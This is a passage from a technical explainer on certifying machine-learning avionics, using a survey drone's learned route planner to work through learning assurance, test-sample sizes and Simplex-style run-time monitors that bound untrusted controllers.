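Learning assurance instead examines how developers built the planner. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops avionics that use machine learning, worked out the best-known version in 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps.

Engineers often draw conventional software development as a V. The work goes down the left side from requirements to code, then up the right side through tests. Machine learning adds a second V, forming a W, because developers have to check the trained model both before and after converting it for the vehicle's computer.

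| Step | What the developers do | Example for the drone's planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirements | State what the system must do, and where | Stay inside the permitted area in daylight, without rain, in wind below 10 metres per second |
| Data management | Collect, label and divide data that match the requirements | Collect winds from every direction, and keep separate data for training, validation and the final test |
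| Learning process management | Choose measures of success and candidate designs | Decide how much worse a bad waypoint is than a slow route |
| Model training | Train candidates, compare them on the validation data and choose one | Settle on one set of weights |
| Learning process verification | Measure the chosen model on the test data and study its failures | Find that routes waste battery in gusty wind |
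| Model implementation | Convert the model for the vehicle's computer | Round the weights to suit a smaller processor |
| Inference model verification | Check speed, memory use and accuracy after the conversion | Confirm that the planner still answers every second and chooses equally good waypoints |
| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data were complete and that the developers used them properly | Ask someone outside the team to look for October winds in the data |
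| Requirements verification | Check the whole system against its requirements | Fly the drone |

The operational design domain determines what data the company needs. If it allows wind up to 10 metres per second but nearly all past surveys took place in light wind, the company must either collect more data or lower the limit. An auditor can trace each requirement to the data that represent it and find the gaps, even though nobody can connect a weight to a requirement.

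A model that performed well on a large computer may behave differently after conversion rounds its weights, and Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that performance guarantees survive the conversion. If the company proves the boundary requirement before rounding the weights, the proof doesn't cover the rounded network that will fly.

### How much test data a model needs

The final test produces a figure such as "2% of routes waste battery". A result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples, n, that keeps the measured error rate within ε of the true rate, except with probability δ:

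n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

If δ is one in a million, ln(2/δ) is about 14.5. The company then needs about 72,500 samples to measure the error rate to within one percentage point (ε = 0.01), and about 725 million to measure it to within one hundredth of a point (ε = 0.0001). Each extra decimal place of precision multiplies the number of samples by 100.

A camera that takes 30 images a second would collect 72,500 in 40 minutes, but the formula requires independent samples, and consecutive images are nearly identical. If images must be ten seconds apart to be independent, the smaller test needs about 200 hours of recording and the larger one 230 years. The samples must also resemble real use, as with the trial flights.

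The larger figure is not always necessary, because Hoeffding's inequality works for any error rate and so requires more data than a nearly perfect model needs. If the model makes no errors, the formula for failure-free test hours also applies to samples. About 138,000 error-free samples support an error rate below one in 10,000 with the same confidence, though few vision systems make no errors on that many varied images.

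Developers can also invalidate the calculation by using the test data too often. If they test 1,000 models and keep the best, they must divide δ by 1,000, which raises the smaller requirement from 72,500 samples to about 107,000. That increase is manageable, but only if they count every model they tested. If they keep adjusting a model after seeing its test results, the test data become training data and the formula no longer applies.

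An aircraft can use several images to detect another aircraft. Suppose its network misses the other aircraft in one image out of 100, and the system raises an alert if the network detects it in any of three images. If the misses were independent, the system would fail to raise an alert once in a million times. But glare that hides the other aircraft in the first image will probably hide it in the next two, so the developers have to measure how often the whole system fails, as Knight and Leveson did for their separately written programs.

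For the drone, this kind of test suits requirements such as battery use, where an error of one percentage point hardly matters. It does not help with a limit of one bad waypoint in 72 billion, because verifying that limit would take more than 200 billion independent samples without a failure.

### Where the rules stand

EASA's most detailed document on the subject is its Concept Paper. EASA describes Issue 02, published in March 2024, as a first set of usable objectives and not as definitive guidance, though developers can already use it to prepare for approval. It covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June, which adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and advanced automation, where a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. Comments on the proposal closed on 12 August.

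The formal rules are at an earlier stage. EASA published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. AIN (2025) reported that it leaves room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas. According to AVweb, comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet published its responses. The proposal sets general standards, and a second will apply them to particular parts of aviation.

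The industry standard is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft due by 31 December. Supporting material and a report on reinforcement learning should follow in June 2027.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned systems, whose behaviour is fixed before use, from systems that keep learning in operation. It sets out principles and planned work, but following it is not enough to get a product approved.

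### PilotEye and runway alerts

The most advanced public example of learned avionics is PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the US manufacturer Avidyne. It uses cameras to look for other aircraft, birds and parachutes, and alerts the pilot, who decides what to do. It supplements existing traffic-avoidance systems. Its networks stay fixed in flight, and Daedalean tests any update before installing it on the ground.

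The FAA and EASA are assessing PilotEye together. *Daedalean PilotEye*, an October 2025 article by the US pilots' association AOPA, reported that PilotEye had passed two of four certification audits and that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. Daedalean had by then agreed to a takeover by Destinus, a maker of unmanned aircraft.

In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois expected EASA to approve runway-overrun alerting first and traffic detection second, possibly within 12 months. An overrun alert warns the crew that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway. AVweb's September 2026 report from EASA's AI conference describes competition finalists and systems on trial, but no certified product. Overrun alerting and traffic detection both give information to a pilot, a role that is much easier to approve than the planner's.

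### How much trust learning assurance can support

Supporters of learning assurance believe it can make a learned component fully trusted. Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's chief executive, told AOPA that the framework developed with EASA applies to any machine-learning process. Gouverneur has a product to sell, but a serious argument supports the claim. Regulators already accept DO-178C's objectives in place of a proven failure rate, and in principle they could accept different objectives for data and training.

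Others expect it to support only modest assurance levels. Dmitriev and colleagues made their cases only for levels D and C in their two studies, and EASA does not plan to accept learned components above those levels at first. The sample-size figures support this view, since measuring an error rate to within one in 10,000 already takes a very large sample, and a hazardous failure is allowed no more than once in 10 million hours.

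The second view has better support for now, because learned avionics have no safety record like the one behind DO-178C. That could change as alerting systems build up years of service, although a good record in giving advice would be weak evidence of safe steering. Proof could also raise the limit for a few components, such as the planner, that have a small number of inputs and a requirement someone can write down exactly.

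The company could reasonably aim for level C or D evidence for the planner, with well-documented data, an honest final test and a proof of the boundary requirement. That evidence would give it good reason to expect sensible routes and very few bad waypoints, but would not justify relying on the planner alone to keep the road safe.

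## Designing trusted software to bound untrusted software

The safety engineer can't show that the planner alone will keep the drone off the road, so the drone needs trusted software that will keep it off the road whatever waypoints the planner sends. This task is much easier than the planner's, because the trusted software only has to stop the drone before it leaves the permitted area, not find a good route.

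### The Simplex architecture

Seto and colleagues named this kind of design the Simplex architecture in 1998, in a paper on safely upgrading control software while it runs. A complex controller is in control during normal operation, and a simple, verified controller can take over from it. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, Lui Sha brought the design to aerospace in 2001 and summed it up as "using simplicity to control complexity".

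Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, compare using trusted software to bound untrusted software to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The student may drive badly as long as the instructor can still step in. The instructor needs to know how much room the car needs to stop, but not why the student accelerated towards a wall.

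This makes the safety evidence largely independent of the complex controller. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out that verifying the protection gets no harder as the complex controller grows. If the survey company retrains its planner, it has to repeat any proof about the planner's weights, but its evidence for the boundary protection remains valid. Like Brat and Pai, Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the complex controller. A planner that headed for the road on every flight would trigger the protection far more often than anyone had planned for.

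### The parts in ASTM F3269

ASTM's standard divides the trusted software into four parts.

| Part | What it does | On the drone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other trusted parts use them | Compares the GPS position with the motion sensors and rejects impossible values |
| Safety monitor | Watches the vehicle, the complex function or both, and decides when to intervene | Compares the distance to the boundary with the trigger threshold |
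| Switch | Passes on the output of either the complex function or a recovery function | Sends the autopilot either the planner's waypoint or a command to stop |
| Recovery function | Keeps the vehicle in a safe state | The autopilot's mode for stopping and holding position |

A monitor can fail badly without an input manager. Computers represent the result of an invalid calculation, such as zero divided by zero, as "not a number", and testing whether that value is smaller than another always returns "false". If a faulty GPS receiver produced it, the test "is the distance to the edge less than 59 metres?" would return "false", and the planner would keep control even with the vehicle on the far side of the road. The complex function's output can also be malformed. While revising the standard, ASTM's working group discussed whether that output should also go through the input manager before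 it reaches the monitor and the switch.

A monitor can check the planner's waypoints or the drone's movement. Checking the waypoints catches any outside the permitted area before the drone moves towards them. But it won't detect when a gust blows the drone off course, or when the drone can reach a waypoint inside the area only by cutting across a bend in the boundary. Checking position and speed detects all three problems, but later. The company could do both, since rejecting a waypoint outside the area takes very little code.

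Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the trusted parts need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. The drone's monitor, switch and input manager, and the autopilot's stopping mode, must therefore reach level B. The company now has an ordinary level B project on a small hand-written program instead of an impossible one on the neural network.

The designers also have to decide when the planner gets control back. If the switch returned control as soon as the drone was 59 metres from the edge again, the planner would probably send the same bad waypoint, because its behaviour is repeatable. The drone would shuttle back and forth until its battery ran low. Hobbs and colleagues describe "latched" designs, which keep the recovery function in charge until a separate release condition holds. For example, the drone could wait until the planner sends a waypoint well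 inside the area, and could return home after a second intervention on the same flight.

### The condition for a safe recovery

A vehicle can obey every safety limit and still be beyond saving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. The monitor therefore can't wait for the vehicle to reach a limit, and has to satisfy a stricter condition:

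*From every state in which the monitor leaves the complex function in control, the recovery function must be able to keep the vehicle safe from then on, even with the longest possible delay and the largest possible measurement error.*

A state is recoverable if the recovery function can keep the vehicle safe starting from that state. The state includes everything that affects the recovery, such as position, speed, wind and battery charge. The vehicle starts in a recoverable state. Before each step, the monitor works out which state the complex function's command would lead to. If that state is recoverable, the monitor lets the command through. If not, the recovery function takes over, and the vehicle stays safe because its present state is recoverable. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The argument does not depend on how the complex function works, so it holds for a neural network,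 a human pilot or a random number generator.

This approach depends on an accurate model of the vehicle and on a recovery that keeps the vehicle safe indefinitely. A drone that has stopped inside the boundary is safe only until its battery runs out, so it must return home or land before then. Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so their recovery might end with them circling clear of terrain until someone decides what to do next.

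### The drone's trigger threshold

For the drone, the condition becomes a stopping-distance calculation. If the drone approaches the edge at speed v, the total delay is t, the drone brakes at a and its position may be wrong by e, the monitor must act at a distance of at least

vt + v²/(2a) + e.

The drone cruises at 15 metres per second through the air, so a tailwind of 5 metres per second carries it over the ground at 20. Suppose the total delay is 0.3 seconds, which covers the age of the position reading, the monitor's calculation and the time the drone takes to tilt back. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, and its position may be wrong by 3 metres, the threshold is

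20 × 0.3 + 20²/(2 × 4) + 3 = 6 + 50 + 3 = 59 metres.

The operational design domain allows wind of up to 10 metres per second, and a tailwind keeps pushing the drone while it brakes. The table shows what happens if ground speed rises, braking weakens to 3 metres per second squared, or both.

| Conditions | Ground speed (m/s) | Braking (m/s²) | Delay (m) | Braking distance (m) | Position error (m) | Threshold (m) |
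| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm air | 15 | 4 | 4.5 | 28.1 | 3 | 36 |
| Tailwind of 5 m/s | 20 | 4 | 6 | 50 | 3 | 59 |
| Tailwind of 5 m/s, weaker braking | 20 | 3 | 6 | 66.7 | 3 | 76 |
| Tailwind of 10 m/s | 25 | 4 | 7.5 | 78.1 | 3 | 89 |
| Tailwind of 10 m/s, weaker braking | 25 | 3 | 7.5 | 104.2 | 3 | 115 |

A monitor with a fixed threshold of 59 metres would satisfy the condition in the first two rows and fail it in the other three. In the last row, the drone could stop 56 metres past the edge, possibly over the road, even if every part of the system worked as specified.

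If the permitted area is a square kilometre, a 115-metre strip along all four sides takes up 41% of it, while a 59-metre strip takes up 22%. It is better for the monitor to recalculate the threshold several times a second from the drone's speed towards the edge, assuming the weakest braking measured in tests, than to use 115 metres everywhere. A drone moving towards the edge at 5 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs only about 9 metres. The monitor also has to allow for the planner speeding the drone up or turning it towards the edge during the 0.3-second delay, which adds a little to each threshold.

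The threshold also depends on the recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of low-altitude cargo drones, in which breaching the boundary ends the flight to keep the aircraft from flying on over a populated area. Shutting off the motors is simpler than braking and works even if the autopilot has failed. But the survey drone flies 100 metres up and would take about 4.5 seconds to fall. Travelling at 20 metres per second, it would land up to 90 metres further on, ignoring air resistance, so the threshold would rise from 59 metres to 99.

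### Coverage

The stopping-distance formula is useful only where its inputs are right. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore have designers describe the complex function's whole intended range of operation, in terms such as speed or sensor range. The designers then check that, at each operating point, a monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. Where either is missing, they must build it or bar the vehicle from operating there.

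| Operating point | Can the monitor detect trouble? | Can the recovery function handle it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wind below 10 m/s, good GPS, charged battery | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Beside the quarry wall, where reflected signals shift the GPS position by 40 metres | No, because the threshold allows for 3 metres | Yes, if something triggers it | Barred, unless the drone gets another way to measure position |
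| Wind of 12 m/s | Yes | Nobody has tested braking in this wind | Barred |
| Too little battery to get home | Yes, if the battery gauge is trusted | Not by holding position, but landing would work | Allowed only within reach of a landing site |

The company based its operational design domain on what the planner could do. Coverage adds a second limit, based on what the protection can do, and the planner may operate only within both. Even if the planner flies well beside the quarry wall, the company can't use it there until the monitor can determine the drone's position.

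Several monitors may also command different actions at once. If a helicopter crosses the quarry, a collision-avoidance monitor might command a dash to the left while the boundary monitor commands a stop. The revised standard requires a clear order of priority, so that the switch never receives conflicting selections. Hobbs and colleagues describe one research system that handles the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may leave its permitted area to avoid hitting the ground. A single program that handles all the dangers together can often find a manoeuvre that avoids them all, but it costs much more to develop.

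### Auto GCAS

The best-known system of this kind in service is the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment. If that path, plus a safety margin, would meet the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, flying nearby, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

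Hobbs and colleagues list the collision-avoidance system's main requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system can prevent collisions only if pilots leave it on, which helps explain why that requirement comes last. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

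The developers needed to define "not to interfere" as a number. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how many seconds remained at that point before a recovery would only just scrape the ground. From these results they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time remaining does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The system therefore has 1.5 seconds in which to act, and its allowances for delay and terrain map errors have to fit within that time. An aircraft at 400 knots covers about 310 metres in 1.5 seconds.

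Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying. Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. The Air Force can accept these gaps in coverage because a trained pilot is still flying. The drone has nobody aboard, so the company has to prevent the planner from flying it into situations the trusted software does not cover.

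Published counts of the system's saves vary. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, which dates from about 2020, credits it with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014, while Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. For the F-22, which has a different version, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves between 2016 and 2021, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Together, these counts give a total of 12 to 15 aircraft, and the true figure is probably higher because the F-16 counts are years old. The F-35 also has the system. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still upgrading it on F-16s, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy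 Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing it too.

According to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground, and the Air Force Research Laboratory believes the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) can prevent 98% of those deaths. Counting the aircraft that Auto GCAS has saved can't confirm the 98% figure, because the count leaves out the crashes it failed to prevent. The saves do show that simple trusted software can rescue a vehicle from a controller that nobody can verify, in this case the pilot, at least when the hazard stays still, appears on a map and can be avoided with one standard maneuver.

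The survey company should reverse the Air Force's priorities, because a needless stop delays surveying by a few minutes, while a missed stop could kill somebody on the road. The company still has reason to keep needless stops rare, since staff who lose half a day to them will start looking for a way to turn off the trusted software.

### Filtering commands

A switch replaces the complex function's command completely, which can make the vehicle lurch, whereas a filter changes the command only as much as safety requires. Filters usually use a control barrier function, whose value h is positive while the vehicle can still be saved and falls to zero when only the strongest possible recovery would be enough.

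For the drone, let d be the distance to the edge after subtracting 9 metres for delay and position error, and let v be the speed towards the edge. With braking of 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs v²/8 metres to stop, so a suitable function is

h = 8d − v².

The filter allows a command only if it satisfies the control-barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero, so h never becomes negative. If u is the acceleration towards the edge, with braking as a negative value, then dh/dt = −8v − 2vu. Setting α to 1 per second and rearranging gives

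u ≤ (8d − v²)/(2v) − 4.

The next table applies this to a drone approaching the edge at 20 metres per second.

| Distance from edge (m) | d (m) | h | Highest acceleration allowed (m/s²) | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99 | 90 | 320 | 4 | No practical limit |
| 79 | 70 | 160 | 0 | The drone may hold its speed but not speed up |
| 69 | 60 | 80 | −2 | The drone must brake at half strength |
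| 59 | 50 | 0 | −4 | The drone must brake fully |

At each moment the filter picks the allowed command closest to the one it received. If the planner's route keeps a steady speed at 69 metres, the filter brakes the drone gently. If the route already turns away from the edge, the filter changes nothing. A switch would not have intervened until 59 metres, and would then have braked fully. A larger α would make the filter intervene later and more sharply.

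The guarantee holds only if the vehicle can always carry out at least one command that the condition allows. If wind cuts the drone's braking to 3 metres per second squared, the last row requires harder braking than the drone can achieve. For a complicated vehicle, finding a function h that avoids this problem is the hardest part of the work. Hobbs and colleagues list lane keeping, walking robots and exoskeletons among the uses of filters. In all three, a sudden switch could itself be unpleasant or harmful.

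### Computing reachable states in flight

Engineers can work out the drone's recoverable states in advance because the boundary doesn't move. When obstacles move, the vehicle has to do this calculation while it operates. It can simulate one recovery, as Auto GCAS does, or compute every state it might reach given the uncertainty in its sensors and its surroundings.

Suppose the drone measures its distance from the edge as 70 metres and its speed as 20 metres per second. A single simulation with a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared predicts that it will stop 14 metres inside the edge. But the measured distance may be off by up to 3 metres and the speed by up to 1 metre per second, and braking may be as weak as 3 metres per second squared. Given these ranges, the drone could stop anywhere from 22 metres inside the edge to 13 metres beyond it. The full calculation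 would therefore trigger the recovery, whereas the single simulation would leave the planner in control.

Musau and colleagues built such a system for a racing car at one-tenth scale. It repeatedly computes every position the car could reach over a short period, and does the same for an opposing car. If the car's region touches an obstacle or the opponent's region, a safety controller takes over. They tested the system with several driving programs, some of them learned, without having to analyse any of the programs. Its weak point is that they compute the opponent's region by assuming the other car will hold its speed and direction. This is reasonable over a fraction of a second, but a car that swerves can leave the region. A larger region would cover swerving, but the safety controller would then take over needlessly more often.

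### Black-Box Simplex

The designs described so far usually need a recovery function verified in advance. Verification is easy when the recovery is "stop" or "pull up", but hard when 15 aircraft are converging on the same point. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each recovery plan just before the vehicle might need it.

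On the drone, the method would work like this:

1. The planner proposes its next waypoint.
2. A second program, also unverified, adds a route from that waypoint to a landing site.
3. A trusted checker simulates the whole plan, including the worst wind, and confirms that the drone would stay inside the boundary and end up on the ground.
4. If the plan passes, the drone flies to the waypoint and stores the rest of the plan.
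5. If the plan fails, or the checker runs out of time, the drone follows the plan it stored earlier.

If the planner then proposes a waypoint across the road, no plan that starts there can pass the check, so the drone lands using the stored plan. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays safe whatever either unverified program does, as long as it starts with a safe plan and the checker is correct. A checker that rejected everything would also keep the vehicle safe, so they also prove that the planner keeps control throughout if its commands always leave a safe plan available, the second program always finds one, and the checker accepts every safe plan.

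In simulations, neural networks flew 15 F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew without the checker. When the checker was added, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart, in a pattern that looked like a roundabout. Engineers still have to verify the checker and need an accurate model of the aircraft for its simulations. The method makes sense when checking a plan is much easier than verifying a program that makes plans.

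### Synergistic Simplex

Safety software is simple partly because it ignores most of the learned software's information, and this can make it overcautious. Perception Simplex, an earlier design for road vehicles, uses a verified laser-based detector to brake for obstacles that the learned system misses. The detector can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so the vehicle may stop for a car parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the learned and trusted software exchange information.

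When the trusted software rejects a plan, it can send back the reason and let the learned software try again. If the new plan passes the same check, the vehicle uses it; otherwise, the vehicle takes the safe action. This adds little risk, since no plan reaches the vehicle without passing the check.

Passing information from untrusted to trusted software is more controversial, because safety standards do not let trusted software rely on unverified output. Bansal and colleagues allow it. Their main condition is that the output comes from a function independent of the one whose faults the trusted software guards against, meaning that neither function feeds the other, directly or indirectly. Lane detection qualifies in their design because it doesn't use the results of obstacle detection. An image-processing step that supplied the obstacle detector would not qualify, because one fault there could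 cause errors in both the detector and its safeguard.

They tested the lane information in a driving simulator, where they made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle. The figures below are from ten runs of each combination.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 1 |
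| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 7 |

In tests in a separate simulator, rejected plans went back to the learned software, and the car got past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs.

Synergistic Simplex reduces needless stops, but its guarantee covers only cases where obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. Bansal and colleagues rightly argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, but their formulas show that Synergistic Simplex adds risk compared with Perception Simplex. Suppose each detector's mistake has a 50% chance of causing a crash if nothing blocks it, and a lane mistake has a 50% chance of misleading the trusted software. If both detectors fail, the chance of a crash is 75% with the learned system alone, 50% with Perception Simplex and 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex. Bansal and colleagues accept this added risk in exchange for fewer stops.

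The drawback may be larger than it looks, because both detectors use the same cameras and laser sensor. Low sun could hide a parked car and the lane markings at the same time, even though neither detector uses the other's output. Knight and Leveson's students wrote their programs separately, and the programs still failed on the same inputs. Before relying on the lane information, a carmaker would have to measure how often the two detectors fail together.

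### Choosing a design for the drone

| Design | What engineers must be able to trust | Where it suits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching at a threshold | The monitor, the switch and a verified recovery function | Fixed hazards with a simple escape |
| Filtering commands | The filter, and a model showing that a safe command always exists | Vehicles that work close to a limit and need smooth control |
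| Computing reachable states | The calculation, and realistic bounds on every error | Moving obstacles and changing conditions |
| Black-Box Simplex | The checker and the vehicle model | Recoveries too complicated to verify in advance |
| Synergistic Simplex | The trusted software and the output it borrows | Protection that often intervenes needlessly for lack of context |

The drone has a fixed boundary and an autopilot that can already stop and hold position, so switching suits it best. A filter would give smoother flight near the edge, but it has to adjust acceleration, and the planner sends only waypoints. To install one, the company would have to modify the autopilot, the one component that already has enough evidence, and then gather new evidence for it. The reachable-state calculation would be worthwhile if the company started surveying among moving trucks.

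The company can still borrow the safer half of Synergistic Simplex. When the monitor rejects a waypoint, it could send the planner a message marking that point as forbidden, and the planner would have one second to propose another. If the second waypoint is also outside the area, the drone would stop. The planner would recover from many of its mistakes long before the drone came near the threshold, and the protection would not depend on anything the planner computes.

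## Judging whether the bounding software can be relied on

The survey company has chosen to switch from the planner to a stop command near the boundary. An assessor must now decide whether this protection has the evidence that the planner lacks. Assessors often want such evidence set out as an assurance argument, which breaks a main claim ("the drone stays inside the permitted area") into smaller claims and supports each with a test, an analysis or a proof. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to a neural-network controller with run-time assurance, using the US military's airworthiness criteria.

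### NASA's four principles

Brat and Pai base their recommendations for NASA on four principles:

- The protection must itself be highly trusted.
- Its assurance must match the risk of the worst outcome it is there to prevent.
- Its assurance must not be lower than that of the software it watches.
- Using it does not excuse developers from assuring the software it watches.

Matching assurance to risk puts the drone's protection at level B. Developers can still break the rule against lower assurance by accident. The code around a neural network usually checks and rescales the sensor data first, and reusing the result in a monitor could save effort. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) warns that the monitor then depends on code with the planner's lower assurance. If that code converted GPS readings to map coordinates wrongly, the planner and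 the monitor would both misjudge where the road was.

Aviation practice also sets a minimum level of assurance for the planner. According to Fenn and colleagues, if the protection is at level A, the learned function must still reach at least level C. If the same two-level gap applies below level A, the drone's planner needs level D. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel thought a fixed network could meet that level.

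The company may claim the reduction only once, so also fitting the drone with a parachute would not justify lowering the planner's level again. The monitor must detect every relevant failure of the learned function in all operating conditions, and no failure of that function may disable the monitor. Fenn and colleagues think isolation could prevent the planner from disabling the monitor, but they doubt that developers can detect every failure of a learned function. Detection is easier for the drone than in most cases, because its monitor only has to detect a move towards the edge.

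### How often the protection may fail

If the planner heads out of bounds once per 1,000 hours, the bounding software can fail at most once in 10,000 demands (occasions when it has to act) to keep escapes to one in 10 million hours. Showing this through testing alone takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. The planner would need 30 million hours to produce that many, so testers have to send bad waypoints themselves. At one a minute, they would finish in 500 hours, but they would have to vary the wind, speed and direction of approach.

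A worse planner makes the job harder.

| Planner heads out of bounds | Protection may fail at most | Failure-free demands needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Once in 10 hours | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| Once in 100 hours | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Once in 10,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

The company's 300 trial hours support only a planner error rate of once in 100 hours, so it should plan for 300,000 test demands until the planner has flown 3,000 hours without an error. This is a practical reason for Brat and Pai's rule that protection does not replace work on the planner.

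The protection also fails if the monitor has stopped working and nobody has noticed. If the monitor's computer breaks down once in 10,000 hours and staff check it every 100 flight hours, a breakdown goes unnoticed for 50 hours on average. The monitor is then out of action for one hour in 200, which is far too often. Checking before every half-hour flight reduces the figure to one hour in 40,000. Hobbs and colleagues suggest watching for a missing "heartbeat", a signal that a working component sends at regular intervals. The drone could stop as soon as the signal is lost.

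### Causes that disable both

These figures assume that the protection is no more likely to fail when the planner does. Suppose 1% of planner errors share a cause that also blinds the monitor. Then the drone leaves the area at least this often:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

That is 100 times the limit, even if the monitor never fails for any other reason. To meet the limit, such a cause must account for fewer than one planner error in 10,000.

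The 500 hours of testing cannot measure this proportion. A tester who sends a bad waypoint on a day with good GPS reception learns only how the monitor handles bad waypoints when reception is good. Learning what causes the planner's own errors requires observing them, and observing 30,000 would again take 30 million hours. The assessor therefore has to search the design for anything that both the planner and the monitor depend on.

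The planner and the monitor both depend on GPS. When the quarry wall reflects GPS signals, the planner chooses its route from the wrong position, and the monitor measures the distance to the edge from that same wrong position. The input manager would probably reject a sudden jump in position, because the motion sensors would show no matching movement, but it might accept an error that grew slowly. The two programs also share the boundary map, so if someone draws the boundary on the wrong side of the road, both will use the wrong boundary.

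The autopilot is easier to overlook. It flies the planner's routes and also carries out the stop, so if it freezes while the drone is heading for the road, the recovery function fails too. Cutting power to the motors through a separate circuit would cover this case but require a larger threshold. Ancel (2024) describes NASA tests of small drones in which the run-time assurance functions ran independently of an unassured autopilot.

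### Other ways the protection can fail

| Problem | How it shows on the drone | What the assessor should ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared sensor, processor or map | Both programs place the drone inside the area while it is over the road | A list of everything both programs depend on |
| Corrupted memory or timing | The monitor uses an overwritten threshold or commands the stop too late | Evidence that the planner cannot reach the monitor's memory or use its processor time |
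| A hazard the monitor cannot observe | The monitor reports no problem as the drone flies into a crane | A measurement that reveals each hazard |
| No safe fallback state | The drone stops correctly, then holds position until its battery runs out | Tests of the recovery from the worst permitted state through to landing |
| A monitor as complex as the planner | Engineers cannot explain why it intervened | Complete requirements, and code traceable to them |
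| Needless interventions | The drone stops with plenty of room, and staff ask for an override | A measured rate of needless stops |
| Repeated switching | The drone shuttles back and forth at the threshold | Tests with a planner that keeps repeating its mistake |

Needless stops can make staff distrust a good monitor. If the planner heads out of bounds once per 1,000 hours and the monitor stops the drone needlessly once per 10 hours, 100 of every 101 stops are needless, so staff who assume that the latest stop is a false alarm will nearly always be right. Brat and Pai accept that a more safety-critical monitor may give more false warnings, and Hobbs and colleagues note that false warnings are tolerable in lifts because people can usually take the stairs. They are tolerable in the drone too, provided staff cannot switch the monitor off.

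Repeated switching means the protection must be more reliable each time it is needed. If one planner error leads to ten approaches to the edge, the protection is needed ten times and must fail in no more than 1 in 100,000 such approaches.

The protection can also create hazards. A sudden stop might cause a collision if a second drone is following closely. Brat and Pai therefore want developers to include the monitor in the safety analysis of the whole vehicle. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) applies hazard analysis to a learned autopilot that flies in formation, with run-time assurance against collisions and boundary breaches.

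### Partitioning

Partitioning keeps a bug in the planner from disabling a monitor that runs on the same computer. A small trusted program gives every other program its own region of memory and share of processor time, and blocks any attempt to take more.

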